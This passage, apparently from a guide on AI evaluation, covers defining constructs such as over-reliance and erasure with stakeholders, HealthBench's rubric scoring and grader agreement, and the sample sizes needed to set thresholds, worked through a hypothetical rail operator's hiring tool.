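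### Why the argument over meaning should come first

Jacobs and Wallach brought this way of thinking to AI in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). They argue that many of the harms researchers call unfairness come from a mismatch between a construct and the thing measured in its place.

One of their examples is software that American health providers use to choose patients for extra care. The programmes are meant for those with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predict the cost of a patient's care instead. Less is spent on people with poor access to care, however ill they are. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Comparing a model's predictions with actual costs would not reveal this fault, because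 even a model that predicted costs perfectly could have it. Somebody who knew that the construct was defined as care needs could have objected to the cost data at the outset.

Jacobs and Wallach noticed that researchers who seemed to be arguing about which fairness formula to use actually disagreed about what fairness means. In hiring, one person may want the operator to interview the same share of applicants from each group. Another may want equally capable applicants to have the same chance of an interview, whatever their group. If the groups differ in experience, the operator may be unable to satisfy both. This is a disagreement about values, and putting it in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

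In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) applied the four levels to generative AI. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. To define it, an evaluator chooses which groups to cover, then lists patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The evaluator also decides how to combine the patterns, for example by adding up the occurrences. All of this happens before anyone chooses annotators, writes their instructions or trains a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories).

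Someone with a disability can read the list of patterns, without knowing how a classifier works, and object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational". If nobody writes the list, the same decisions are still made, either by whoever writes the annotators' instructions or by the annotators themselves. Wallach and colleagues describe two widely used stereotype benchmarks that left crowd workers to rely on their own understanding of the word "stereotype". Workers may have differed on whether a factually true generalisation counts as one.

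Unlike Adcock and Collier, Wallach and colleagues apply the term "validity" both to a construct's definition and to how well the scores fit it. This is reasonable, but it makes "we validated our measure" ambiguous. A buyer of a hiring tool should ask whether the vendor means that recruiters and applicants endorsed its definition of over-reliance, or that its scores match a definition that nobody outside the company has seen.

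The two arguments also aren't fully separate. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that cost and feasibility often force evaluators to change a definition. Suppose a panel of recruiters and applicants agrees that over-reliance includes following the chatbot's summaries, and the evaluator then drops this part because the operator keeps no record of the chats. The panel has lost something it asked for and may never find out. Evaluators should therefore show any change to the people who agreed to the original wording.

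### Face, content and consequential validity

Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". They recommend treating the kinds of validity as different kinds of evidence about one question, whether the scores mean what people take them to mean. Three of these kinds of evidence are useful before any scores exist.

Face validity is the extent to which a definition or test looks reasonable to the people who read it. It is subjective and proves little by itself, but it is easy to check, and a failure is informative. For example, a recruiter who is shown a definition of over-reliance as "agreeing with the tool" might point out that the tool is usually right.

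Content validity is how well a definition covers the most important parts of an idea and leaves out what doesn't belong. Later, it also includes whether the test matches the definition. A definition that mentions only rankings would have poor content validity at the rail operator, because recruiters also ask the chatbot about borderline applicants and can act on its answers. People who know the subject well are the best judges of content validity.

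Consequential validity concerns the effects of measurement itself, including unintended ones. If the operator publishes each recruiter's override rate, recruiters may override correct rankings to look independent. Some scholars treat such effects as separate from a score's accuracy. Evaluators should look for them either way, because they can harm people and make later scores meaningless.

Other kinds of evidence, such as whether scores agree with an established measure or predict later events, are available only once there is something to score.

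### From an interview to a context brief

Holmes and colleagues offer a procedure they call context specification for turning interviews into a definition. It starts with the system's purpose and likely uses, a list of the people involved, the constraints on the work, any relevant documents and logs, and the applicable rules. The evaluator then elicits people's concerns, groups and filters them into named constructs, and makes a first attempt to connect each construct to observable signs.

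This last step relies on what Holmes and colleagues call a linking mechanism, a plausible path from the tool's behaviour, through what people do with it, to a result that matters. For example, the tool may rank a capable applicant low, and recruiters who are short of time may never open the application. Writing down the path shows where to look for evidence. Here, evaluators could observe recruiters or examine records of which applications they open.

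The resulting context brief lists the people, the decisions the evaluation should inform, the constraints, the linking mechanisms, and what is still uncertain. It also contains a table that connects each item people raised to a construct and to candidate indicators. Holmes and colleagues stop at the constructs in their published table for the rail operator, so the last two columns here illustrate how an evaluator might finish it.

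| Item | Construct | Candidate indicator | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save time or create rework? | Productivity | Total staff hours per filled post, including corrections | Time records at work |
| Do staff over-rely on it and lose skills? | Over-reliance | Misplaced applicants whom recruiters leave where they are | A trial with recruiters |
| Does it shift liability to frontline staff? | Accountability | Whom managers ask to explain a bad shortlist | Interviews and incident files |
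| Who gains, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Interview rates for equally capable applicants from different groups | Tests of the tool, then real shortlists |

The constructs in the middle column are also open to dispute. The second item still has no construct for lost skills, and the recruiter who complained about taking the blame for a list they had 90 minutes to check might find "accountability" too neutral a name. Holmes and colleagues want constructs to be neutral and precise so that different people read them the same way. The brief can quote the person's own words beside the construct to preserve the original concern.

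The procedure is demanding. Holmes and colleagues expect a team to combine technical skill with experience of measurement and of working with the public, a combination they admit many organisations lack. They also assume that policies, process maps and incident logs exist and are accurate, which is often untrue. An operator that doesn't record overrides would have to start recording them, or say in the brief that it can't yet answer questions about them.

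### Where the brief fits in a full evaluation

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a framework from an overlapping team, divides an evaluation into six stages, starting with context specification. Each stage ends with a document that the next one uses.

| Stage | Main work | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Find out what matters and name the constructs | Context brief |
| Identify | Choose methods, scenarios and participants | Evaluation design plan |
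| Represent | Run trials with people, and automated tests alongside them | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Connect the observations to the constructs | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Explain the results to the people who must act on them | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Watch for changes after deployment | Continuous monitoring plan |

Schwartz and colleagues trace a concern about over-reliance through all six stages at a school considering a chatbot. The worry is that teachers and students will let the chatbot make decisions and judgements for them. In the design stage, the evaluators narrow this to changes in how people review content and hand over decisions. By the analysis stage, they are examining how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes.

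Tracing a number back to a concern in this way makes weak links easier to spot. For example, a teacher might check fewer quizzes because the last 50 were sound, which could be sensible. To distinguish this from over-reliance, the evaluator would need some quizzes with mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues also have evaluators finalize the metrics in the analysis stage, after the trials. This leaves room to adjust a metric until the results look good, although the requirement to document every departure from the plan should make that easier to detect.

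Neither team has tested its method in a real deployment; the rail operator and the school are both vignettes. Schwartz and colleagues argue that their framework strengthens several kinds of validity, but they infer this from its design and report no measurements. An experienced evaluator might arrive at equally good constructs without either method. For now, the reasons to write a context brief are that it takes fairly little work and gives other people a written account they can dispute.

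### What happened when 23 people examined a definition

The evidence is better for one part of the process, asking people outside the research team whether a definition is right. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) did this for "erasure", a way language can harm social groups, in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*.

They started from a definition of erasure that Emily Corvi and colleagues published in 2025. Erasure, roughly, is speech that takes power away from a group by treating people as more alike than they are, and so reinforces a harmful social hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues listed 12 patterns of erasure. Six treat unequal circumstances as equal, for example by playing down what a group has suffered. The other six treat different people or groups as the same, or deny or exclude those who differ, for example by claiming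 that a group doesn't exist.

Nguyen and colleagues held six two-hour workshops in New York City, with 23 participants in all. They designed each activity to produce particular kinds of evidence about the definition.

| Activity | What participants did | Main evidence sought |
|---|---|---|
| Experiences | Saw a few examples, without the word "erasure", and wrote down similar ones from their own lives | Face and content validity |
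| Definitions | Heard the word and defined it themselves | Face and content validity |
| Examples | Wrote examples of speech that they thought caused erasure | Face and content validity, and whether the idea is coherent |
| Labels | Marked 40 short statements as erasure, another kind of harm or harmless | Content validity, and where the boundaries lie |
| Published definition | Read and annotated the definition and its patterns | Face and content validity, and differences from related harms |
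| Scenarios | Discussed longer cases involving AI systems | Consequential validity |

The researchers also used most of the activities to judge whether the definition was relevant to participants and took account of different people's values. A pilot session began with the published patterns, but people found them too complicated, so the researchers moved them near the end. This also meant that participants described erasure in their own words before seeing the experts' version.

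Participants largely confirmed the core of the definition. They said erasure happens to groups as well as individuals and strengthens existing disadvantage. Many of their examples matched a published pattern. One participant who had said they were Taiwanese was told "you're a Chinese guy", and another objected to people treating India as homogeneous.

Support was weaker for six of the 12 patterns, including threats of exclusion and refusals to make special arrangements for a group, because participants gave no examples of their own. They accepted these patterns once they saw them, but Nguyen and colleagues note that people who are shown a definition tend to say it looks reasonable. Such agreement is evidence of little more than face validity.

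The disputes were about where erasure begins and ends:

- **Whether a dominant group can suffer it.** Participants often labelled "No straight people are allowed here" as harmful but not erasure, because of that group's position in society.
- **Whether the speaker matters.** Some wanted to know who was talking before they decided. An AI system belongs to no social group, but one participant argued that its answers represent the company that runs it and should meet a higher standard than a friend's remarks.
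- **When exclusion counts.** Participants accepted an event for women only. They called it erasure when the announcement added that trans women should go elsewhere, because this denied that trans women are women.

Participants also gave examples of erasure that the definition did not cover. Some saw erasure in controlling a story by leaving out information, which determines what people come to believe. Others mentioned failing to credit a culture for what it created, such as when mahjong was repackaged for white audiences. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding this failure to the list. A few participants included labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA", which let people dismiss someone without listening. It is less clear that these labels belong, since they refer to opinions, not marginalised groups.

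The gap most useful to test designers concerned harm that appears only across many outputs. In one scenario, an AI system writes five love stories in which every couple is a man and a woman, and no single story is offensive. One participant said it would be erasure if the system still made the same assumption after 100 prompts. The published definition concerns individual pieces of speech, so an evaluator who applied it to one story at a time could pass all 100.

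A definition of this harm has to refer to a set of outputs, and the evaluator has to collect enough of them. Suppose a fair system would write about a same-sex couple in 5% of its love stories (an invented figure). The chance that five stories would include none is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the five in the scenario prove almost nothing. The chance that 100 stories would include none is 0.6%. The rail operator's chatbot also has to be evaluated on a set of outputs. Writing "no relevant employer" about a foreign railway in a single summary could be a slip, but doing so in every such summary would shut out a group of applicants.

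The sample limits what anyone can conclude from the workshops. All 23 participants attended sessions in one city, and they leaned politically liberal, which matters for such a political subject. Seventeen were aged 25 to 34, 14 used AI every day, and all had at least some college education. The researchers invited 57 people, and those who came may have cared more about the subject. A different group might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere, particularly on exclusion and dominant groups.

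Nguyen and colleagues also tested only one definition and didn't build a measure from it. Their work shows that two hours with members of the public can reveal gaps in a definition written by experts, but not that the repaired definition leads to better measurements. The participants had no authority over the wording, since the researchers involved them to improve the definition and not because they had a right to decide it.

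Nguyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators with less time keep at least three activities: experiences, labels and the published definition. They also advise asking directly what is missing, because a general request for comments mostly brings approval.

### Over-reliance, defined

The rail operator can now improve on the rough definition from the beginning, which was accepting a wrong ranking that the recruiter would have got right alone. Bean and colleagues recommend saying what a construct excludes as well as what it includes, especially when people disagree about its meaning, and measuring its parts separately. A fuller version could say that a recruiter over-relies on the tool when all of these are true of an applicant:

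- The tool has put the applicant on the wrong side of the interview line.
- The recruiter leaves the applicant there.
- The recruiter would have placed the applicant correctly without the tool, with the same total time for the whole batch.
- The recruiter did not notice the mistake.

The tool's ranking of an applicant could be defined as "wrong" when a panel of working controllers and experienced recruiters reads the full application, without seeing the rank, and reaches a different judgment. The panel has to consider how applicants handle disruption, or it will repeat the tool's mistake.

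The definition covers both unsuitable applicants whom the recruiter leaves ranked too high and capable ones left too low. It also covers following the chatbot's summary or the order of the list, not only the score. Like the rough version, it excludes agreement with a correct ranking, mistakes the recruiter would have made alone, and the gradual loss of skill. It also excludes what recruiters say about trusting the tool, because someone can praise it in a survey and still check every application.

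Two borderline cases need a decision before anyone designs a test.

In one, the recruiter never opened the application, as happened to the foreign-trained controller in the earlier interview. The definition counts this case because the recruiter let the ranking decide what to read. Without the tool, the recruiter would have had to spread the 90 minutes over the whole pile, and even half a minute might have been enough to notice a national railway. The case could also be seen as a workload problem, since the recruiter formed no opinion of this applicant. The evaluator should report it separately, because more training in spotting errors won't help with applications that nobody opens.

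In the other, the recruiter sees that the ranking is wrong but leaves it, because a manager questions every override. The applicant still loses the interview. But this recruiter doesn't trust the tool too much, so a warning about its mistakes would change nothing. The fourth condition excludes the case from over-reliance, and the brief should list it under accountability. Both kinds of recruiter leave the error in place, so to tell them apart the evaluator would have to ask them afterwards whether they had noticed it, without revealing their answers to the manager.

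These decisions can change the result more than the choice of formula does. In a hypothetical trial with 20 uncorrected errors, the recruiter never opened the application in eight cases, read it and agreed with the tool in five, noticed the error but feared the manager in four, and would have made the same mistake without the tool in three.

| What counts as over-reliance | Cases |
|---|---|
| Every uncorrected error | 20 |
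| Only errors that the recruiter would have avoided alone | 17 |
| The same, without those that the recruiter noticed | 13 |
| The same, without applications that the recruiter never opened | 5 |

The definition above gives 13. A vendor would have reason to prefer five, and a manager who wants to blame recruiters might prefer 20. The recruiters could object to 13, because the word "over-reliance" makes the eight unread applications sound like their fault even though someone else set the time limit. The evaluator can answer this objection without changing the count by reporting those eight under a plainer name, such as "applications nobody read", next to the minutes the operator allowed for reading them.

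## Building the test, the score and the threshold

The definition determines which cases count as over-reliance, but the evaluator still has to decide which test cases to create, how to score them and how many cases of over-reliance are too many. Two older methods help with these decisions, one that software engineers use to choose measurements and one that safety engineers use to work out how a system could cause an accident. They lead to different tests even for the same concern, which here is that a capable applicant misses an interview because recruiters trusted a bad ranking.

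### From a goal to a metric

Organisations tend to measure whatever their systems already record and then look for a use for the figures. In the 1980s Victor Basili, a software researcher at the University of Maryland, and colleagues reversed this order with the goal, question, metric method, which they first used to study defects in NASA projects. The evaluator writes down a goal, then questions whose answers would show how close the organisation is to it, then metrics to answer them with.

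A goal in this method has a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. The rail operator could aim to assess (purpose) over-reliance (issue) in recruiters' use of the ranking tool (object) from the applicants' perspective (viewpoint). A finance manager's viewpoint would lead to other questions, such as how many hours the checking takes.

| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| How often do recruiters leave a wrong ranking in place? | Share of planted errors that survive into the shortlist |
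| How often would they make the same mistake alone? | Share of the same applicants whom recruiters misplace without the tool |
| Do they read the applications concerned? | Share of misplaced applicants whose files recruiters open |
| Do they notice the errors they leave? | Share of uncorrected errors that recruiters mention in a confidential interview |

The override rate is the easiest figure to get, but it isn't in the table because it isn't enough to answer any of these questions by itself. The method includes no check that these are the right questions, so if nobody thinks of unread applications, the table will have no row for them.

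A metric becomes a requirement only when somebody states which value is good enough. Suzanne and James Robertson, who created the Volere template for recording requirements, call this statement a fit criterion. It lets anyone check whether a system meets the requirement. For example, "Recruiters should not rely on the tool too much" could become "In a trial with planted errors, recruiters misplace at most 10 (an invented limit) more applicants per 100 with the tool than without it."

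Maalej and colleagues recommend being equally specific about AI systems, where people often settle for "as accurate as possible". Exact values are hard to agree on early in a project, so they suggest levels, such as 80–89.9% precision in the first release and over 90% in the second. Precision is the share of the applicants selected by a tool who deserve to be selected. Two tools at the same level can still differ greatly. One with 89.9% precision makes about half as many wrong selections as one with 80%.

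### From a loss to a constraint

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from what people are unwilling to lose. Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisation, so an accident can happen even if every component works as intended. For the rail operator, the analysis could go like this:

1. Stakeholders name the losses they find unacceptable. Applicants name the loss of a fair chance at the job.
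2. The analysts describe hazards, meaning states of the system that lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. One hazard is a shortlist that leaves out a capable applicant whose application nobody has read. In the earlier interview, this state did no harm only because a colleague recognised the controller's name.
3. They turn the hazard into a constraint: recruiters must read an application before rejecting it.
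4. They draw the control structure, which shows who can direct whom and what information comes back. Managers set the time limit, recruiters approve the shortlist and the vendor updates the tool. No information comes back about capable people whom the operator rejected.
5. They go through each control action, such as approving a shortlist, and ask when it would be unsafe.
6. They write scenarios that explain why somebody might act unsafely, and add constraints to prevent it.

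STPA distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe.

| Unsafe control action | At the rail operator | Scenario | Added constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A recruiter doesn't move a capable applicant up | The chatbot's summary said "no relevant employer" | Recruiters see the application before the summary |
| Somebody takes it when it is dangerous | A recruiter approves a list with unread applications | The recruiter had 90 minutes for 160 applications | The system blocks approval until a recruiter has opened every file |
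| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A manager answers an escalated case after the interview list closes | Nobody set a deadline for replies | The list stays open until every escalated case has an answer |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A recruiter stops reading after the top 30 | The best-ranked applicants come first | The first reading is in random order |

The goal, question, metric method led to an experiment on recruiters. STPA led mainly to changes in how recruiters work and to yes-or-no checks, such as whether a list ever closed with a case unanswered. It also identified causes that recruiters don't control, which would help the employees who worry about being blamed. But recruiters could satisfy the second constraint by clicking through 160 files without reading them, so the operator would still need the experiment.

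### What 791 published measures cover

The operator could look for an existing measure instead of designing one. *Measuring What Matters: Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 papers and records which part or parts of an AI system each one examines. Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks is a separate work with a similar title.

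| Part of the system | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| The model | 57.3% |
| Its output | 42.6% |
| The interaction between users and output | 25.4% |
| Data or other input | 16.2% |

Nearly half of the measures concern fairness, and 87.5% of those assess the model or its output. The operator would therefore find many ways to compare how the tool ranks different groups, but few ways to check whether recruiters correct errors equally for each group. For over-reliance, it would find acceptance rates, which show how often people follow a system's suggestions. These rates also include agreement with good suggestions, which the operator's definition of over-reliance excludes.

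Rismani and colleagues also matched each measure to a hazard and a harm. They found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm users later experienced. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with a discussion of suitable thresholds. None of the papers explained how to use its measures for long-term monitoring.

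The search covered papers up to August 2023, so it largely missed the recent work on chatbots. Matching measures to harms also took a good deal of judgement. A missing threshold isn't always a fault, because a hospital and a music service may reasonably set different limits for the same measure. Failing to link a measure to a harm is more serious, because then nobody knows whether a better score makes anyone better off.

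### How HealthBench turns medical judgement into points

Evaluators can count misplaced applicants, but a chatbot's written answers are harder to score. A common solution is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians who had between them practised in 60 countries worked on it.

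*Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language model generated most of the conversations, which the developers filtered for relevance, realism and consistency. Physicians then wrote criteria for each conversation. Several physicians validated another 34 criteria, which apply across many conversations and cover critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model's score for an answer is:

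points for all the criteria it meets ÷ total of the positive points available

A negative criterion describes something bad, so an answer that meets it loses points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from a test of their own company's medical assistant. A user asks for help with a haemophilia patient who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure keeps falling.

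| Criterion | Points | Did the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No |

The answer earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, which Ravichandran and colleagues' version of the formula raises to zero. Without the negative criterion, it would have scored 28%. An answer that also gave the correct dose, but still didn't tell the user to call for help, would have scored 60% without the negative criterion and 20% with it. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how far good advice can make up for a dangerous omission.

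*GAPS* (2025), a competing benchmark, criticises HealthBench for not explaining clearly why some criteria have more weight than others. The weights made little difference when DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. They scored HealthBench's model answers with the physicians' points and again with equal points, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.993. But they had dropped the negative criteria, so this doesn't show that penalties are unimportant.

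### How far a model agrees with physicians

Physicians can't read every answer from every new model, so a language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI compared its decisions with physicians' using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies met criteria and how well it identifies unmet ones. Accuracy would be misleading because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that marked every criterion as met would therefore be 77% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

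GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from an independent rerun on 3,000 answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with them at about the same rate. The model was therefore about as reliable as another physician, but the physicians weren't very consistent. The comparison also covered only the 34 shared criteria, not the thousands physicians wrote for single conversations.

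Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgements to find out why they disagreed. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Most of the disagreement remained unexplained. These findings suggest that giving the rail operator's expert panel the full application may reduce disagreement more than replacing its strictest member would.

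More recent graders do better on other tests. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a grader with a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority vote of three physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.904 against a similar reference. A majority vote is an easier target than separate physicians' grades because it removes some of their disagreement, so the improvement over 0.709 isn't all due to better grading.

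A model and a clinician can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues had three language models judge whether medical answers were complete. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician said the answer should have warned against exercising with weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's output cited missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. The models were GPT-5 Mini and two older ones, and stronger models may match clinicians' reasons more often. An evaluator who wants to improve a chatbot, not only rank it, should still compare reasons as well as verdicts.

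### Errors that no criterion anticipates

In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. About a third come from doctors who were trying to make the models fail, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI's clinical version of GPT-5.4 scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The test's designers also made difficult conversations 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been, so the scores don't show how well a model handles an average day's questions.

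Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested the rubrics instead of the models. They took answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had a language model insert one error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, into a copy of each answer. They then scored the original and the altered answer with the same rubric. Twelve reviewers with clinical training examined 117 pairs, and 80% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

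The most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original scored higher, counting each tie as half, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HealthBench's rubrics reached 0.599, and those of the newer HealthBench Professional were close to chance. HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so it has fewer opportunities to catch an error. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics missed most often, although clinicians had no doubt that these errors mattered.

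Real errors may differ from planted ones, and some of the original answers probably contained errors too. But the explanation is convincing, because missing requirements leave the same gap in a software test. An answer that recommends a hundredfold overdose of paracetamol would still meet a criterion such as "recommends paracetamol". Farrow and colleagues also tried an automated fact-checker with a search engine on 380 tied pairs. It detected about 78% of the planted errors but flagged something in 55% of the originals.

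The rail operator could make the same mistake with the chatbot's summaries. A rubric that gives points for naming the applicant's last employer and years of service would give full marks to a summary that also includes a made-up dismissal. The operator can reduce this risk by having someone compare a sample of summaries with the applications without using a rubric, then adding a criterion to the rubric for each new kind of error.

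### Whether patients had a part

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and patients seem to have had little or no part in them. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) examined eight benchmarks that include questions about people's own health data. Developers had consulted end users directly for two of them, but not for HealthBench. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians help define what a good answer looks like and that their feedback becomes rubrics. It describes no such role for patients.

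Physicians are the right people to judge whether a dose is correct, but they know less about whether a frightened person would understand the answer or could afford to follow it. HealthBench has criteria for clear communication, but physicians decided what counts as clear. The published scores don't show whether patients would have chosen different criteria or weights. The operator would face the same uncertainty if only recruiters wrote the rubric for its chatbot.

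The choice of questions matters as much as the criteria. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.7% of 18,707 questions in six public benchmarks involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts. A model could answer all of those questions badly with almost no effect on its average score.

### A test of over-reliance with numbers

Evaluators can also use rubrics to score people's behaviour. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning* (Briggs, Westling and Skeadas) does this for over-reliance in the hypothetical school from the CIRCLE framework. Students take a quiz written by a chatbot, and evaluators turn questions about the students' behaviour into yes-or-no criteria, such as "the student inquired via subsequent prompts whether their answers were correct". A "yes" could mean sensible checking or a habit of letting the chatbot decide, as the paper partly acknowledges.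 A comparison with people who work without the tool gives clearer evidence of over-reliance.

The results of the following trial for the rail operator are invented. The evaluators prepare 100 small sets of applications in which the tool wrongly ranks a weak candidate first. They randomly assign recruiters to see the applications either with the ranking or without it, and give both groups the same total time. Recruiters with the tool accept the bad ranking in 62 of 100 cases, while recruiters without it pick the same weak candidate in 20.

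difference = 0.62 − 0.20 = 0.42

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063

95% interval = 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.063, or about 0.30 to 0.54

The tool therefore adds about 42 mistakes per 100 bad rankings, though the data are consistent with 30 to 54. Reporting only the 62 mistakes made with the tool would blame it for some that recruiters make anyway. The operator had planned to stop the trial if recruiters using the tool failed to correct more than 20% of the errors they would have caught alone. Recruiters without the tool avoided 80 of the 100 mistakes, and those with it made at least 42 of those 80, or 53%, so the trial should stop.

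An error counts under accountability instead if the recruiter noticed it but was afraid to correct it. If recruiters say in confidential interviews that this happened in seven of the 62 cases, the estimate falls from 42 to 35.

The interval is too narrow if the cases aren't independent. Suppose ten recruiters in each condition judge ten piles each. A careless recruiter then contributes several mistakes, so the trial provides less information than one with 200 separate recruiters. With a fairly weak correlation of 0.1 between one recruiter's cases, the interval widens to about 25 to 59. The conclusion still holds here, but it might not with a smaller effect.

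The trial also needs piles that the tool ranks correctly. Without them, recruiters would soon realise that the top candidate is always wrong, and someone who rejected every ranking would get a perfect score. Suppose that when the tool is right, recruiters choose correctly in 95 of 100 cases with it and 80 without it. The tool then prevents 15 mistakes per 100 good rankings and adds 42 per 100 bad ones. If *e* is the share of rankings that are bad, the two effects cancel when:

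15 × (1 − *e*) = 42 × *e*, so *e* ≈ 26%

The tool reduces total mistakes, despite the over-reliance, if fewer than about a quarter of its rankings are bad. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which applicants and passengers might dispute.

### Who should set the threshold

An evaluator can work out how many applicants each possible limit would affect. But expertise in statistics doesn't qualify anyone to decide on applicants' behalf how many capable people may lose an interview so that hiring goes faster, because that is a question of values. Maalej and colleagues want stakeholders to decide which failures are acceptable, to whom and how often. At the rail operator, the manager responsible for the tool could sign the limit after a panel with applicants' representatives has agreed to it or recorded its objections. The vendor should supply evidence but not choose the limit,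 because it profits from a generous one. Everyone should agree on the limit before seeing the results.

Using an existing threshold avoids arguments about where to set one, but the threshold may not suit the case. Rismani and colleagues mention the disparate impact rule, under which a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Suppose the operator interviews 20% of domestic applicants and eight of 50 foreign-trained applicants, or 16%, which is exactly 80% of the domestic rate. The operator passes, but it would fail if it interviewed one fewer foreign-trained applicant.

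The operator must also decide in advance how to treat an uncertain result. It could approve the tool only if the whole interval lies below the limit, or reject it only if the whole interval lies above. The second rule rewards small trials. With ten cases in each condition, and six mistakes with the tool against two without, the interval runs from about 1 to 79 points. Under that rule, the tool would pass the fit criterion's 10-point limit even though the best estimate is 40 points. Applicants are better off with the first rule because it gives the operator and the vendor a reason to collect enough evidence.

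### What a strict limit costs to verify

Rare failures need many cases. Suppose the operator wants the chatbot to omit a foreign-trained applicant's railway experience in no more than 1% of summaries. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

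To support a limit of 1%, the operator needs about 300 cases with no failures, and another 300 for each other group it wants to protect. If foreign-trained people make up 5% of applicants, a random sample needs about 6,000 applicants to include 300 of them.

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate they leave plausible | Random sample needed for a 5% group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 600 |
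| 60 | 5% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60,000 |

The recruiter in the earlier interview had 160 applications in a batch, so 6,000 would take 38 batches. A chatbot must also fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that fails in 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If the evaluators allow one failure, they need about 475 cases to support the same limit.

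If the operator's records show where applicants trained, it can select 300 foreign-trained applicants directly and avoid most of the sampling. It can also write test applications, but 300 copies of one application with different names would not be 300 independent cases. Somebody still has to judge the summaries, and if three panel members each spend ten minutes on every case, 300 cases take 150 hours.

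A model grader would be cheaper, but its errors matter more as the limit gets stricter. If it wrongly flags 5% of good summaries, it will raise about 15 false alarms in 300 cases, which the panel can check in a few hours. Missed failures are harder to deal with. If the grader misses half of them, 300 cases without a confirmed failure support a limit of only 2%, and the operator needs 600 to support 1%. The evaluators can estimate how many failures the grader misses by giving it summaries with planted omissions.

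An operator with only 60 suitable applications can't verify the 1% limit, however well the chatbot performs. It could publish the 5% limit that its evidence supports and have recruiters read every foreign-trained applicant's file in full until it has more cases.

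## Learning how much each error matters from people's choices

The rail operator weighted all mistakes equally when it estimated the conditions under which the tool prevents more mistakes than it adds. But an applicant may care most about capable people who miss an interview, while a recruiter may care more about hours spent interviewing people who can't do the job. Combining the two errors in one score requires deciding how many unnecessary interviews are as bad as turning away one capable applicant, and few people can answer that when asked.

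Metric elicitation infers how much each error matters from a person's choices. The person is shown two classifiers, in this case two versions of the tool that sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject", and the number of errors each would make. They say which is better, then see another pair. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and showed how to choose the pairs so that a few answers are enough.

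### One angle for two errors

The tool can be right or wrong about each kind of applicant, so there are four possible results, which together form a confusion matrix.

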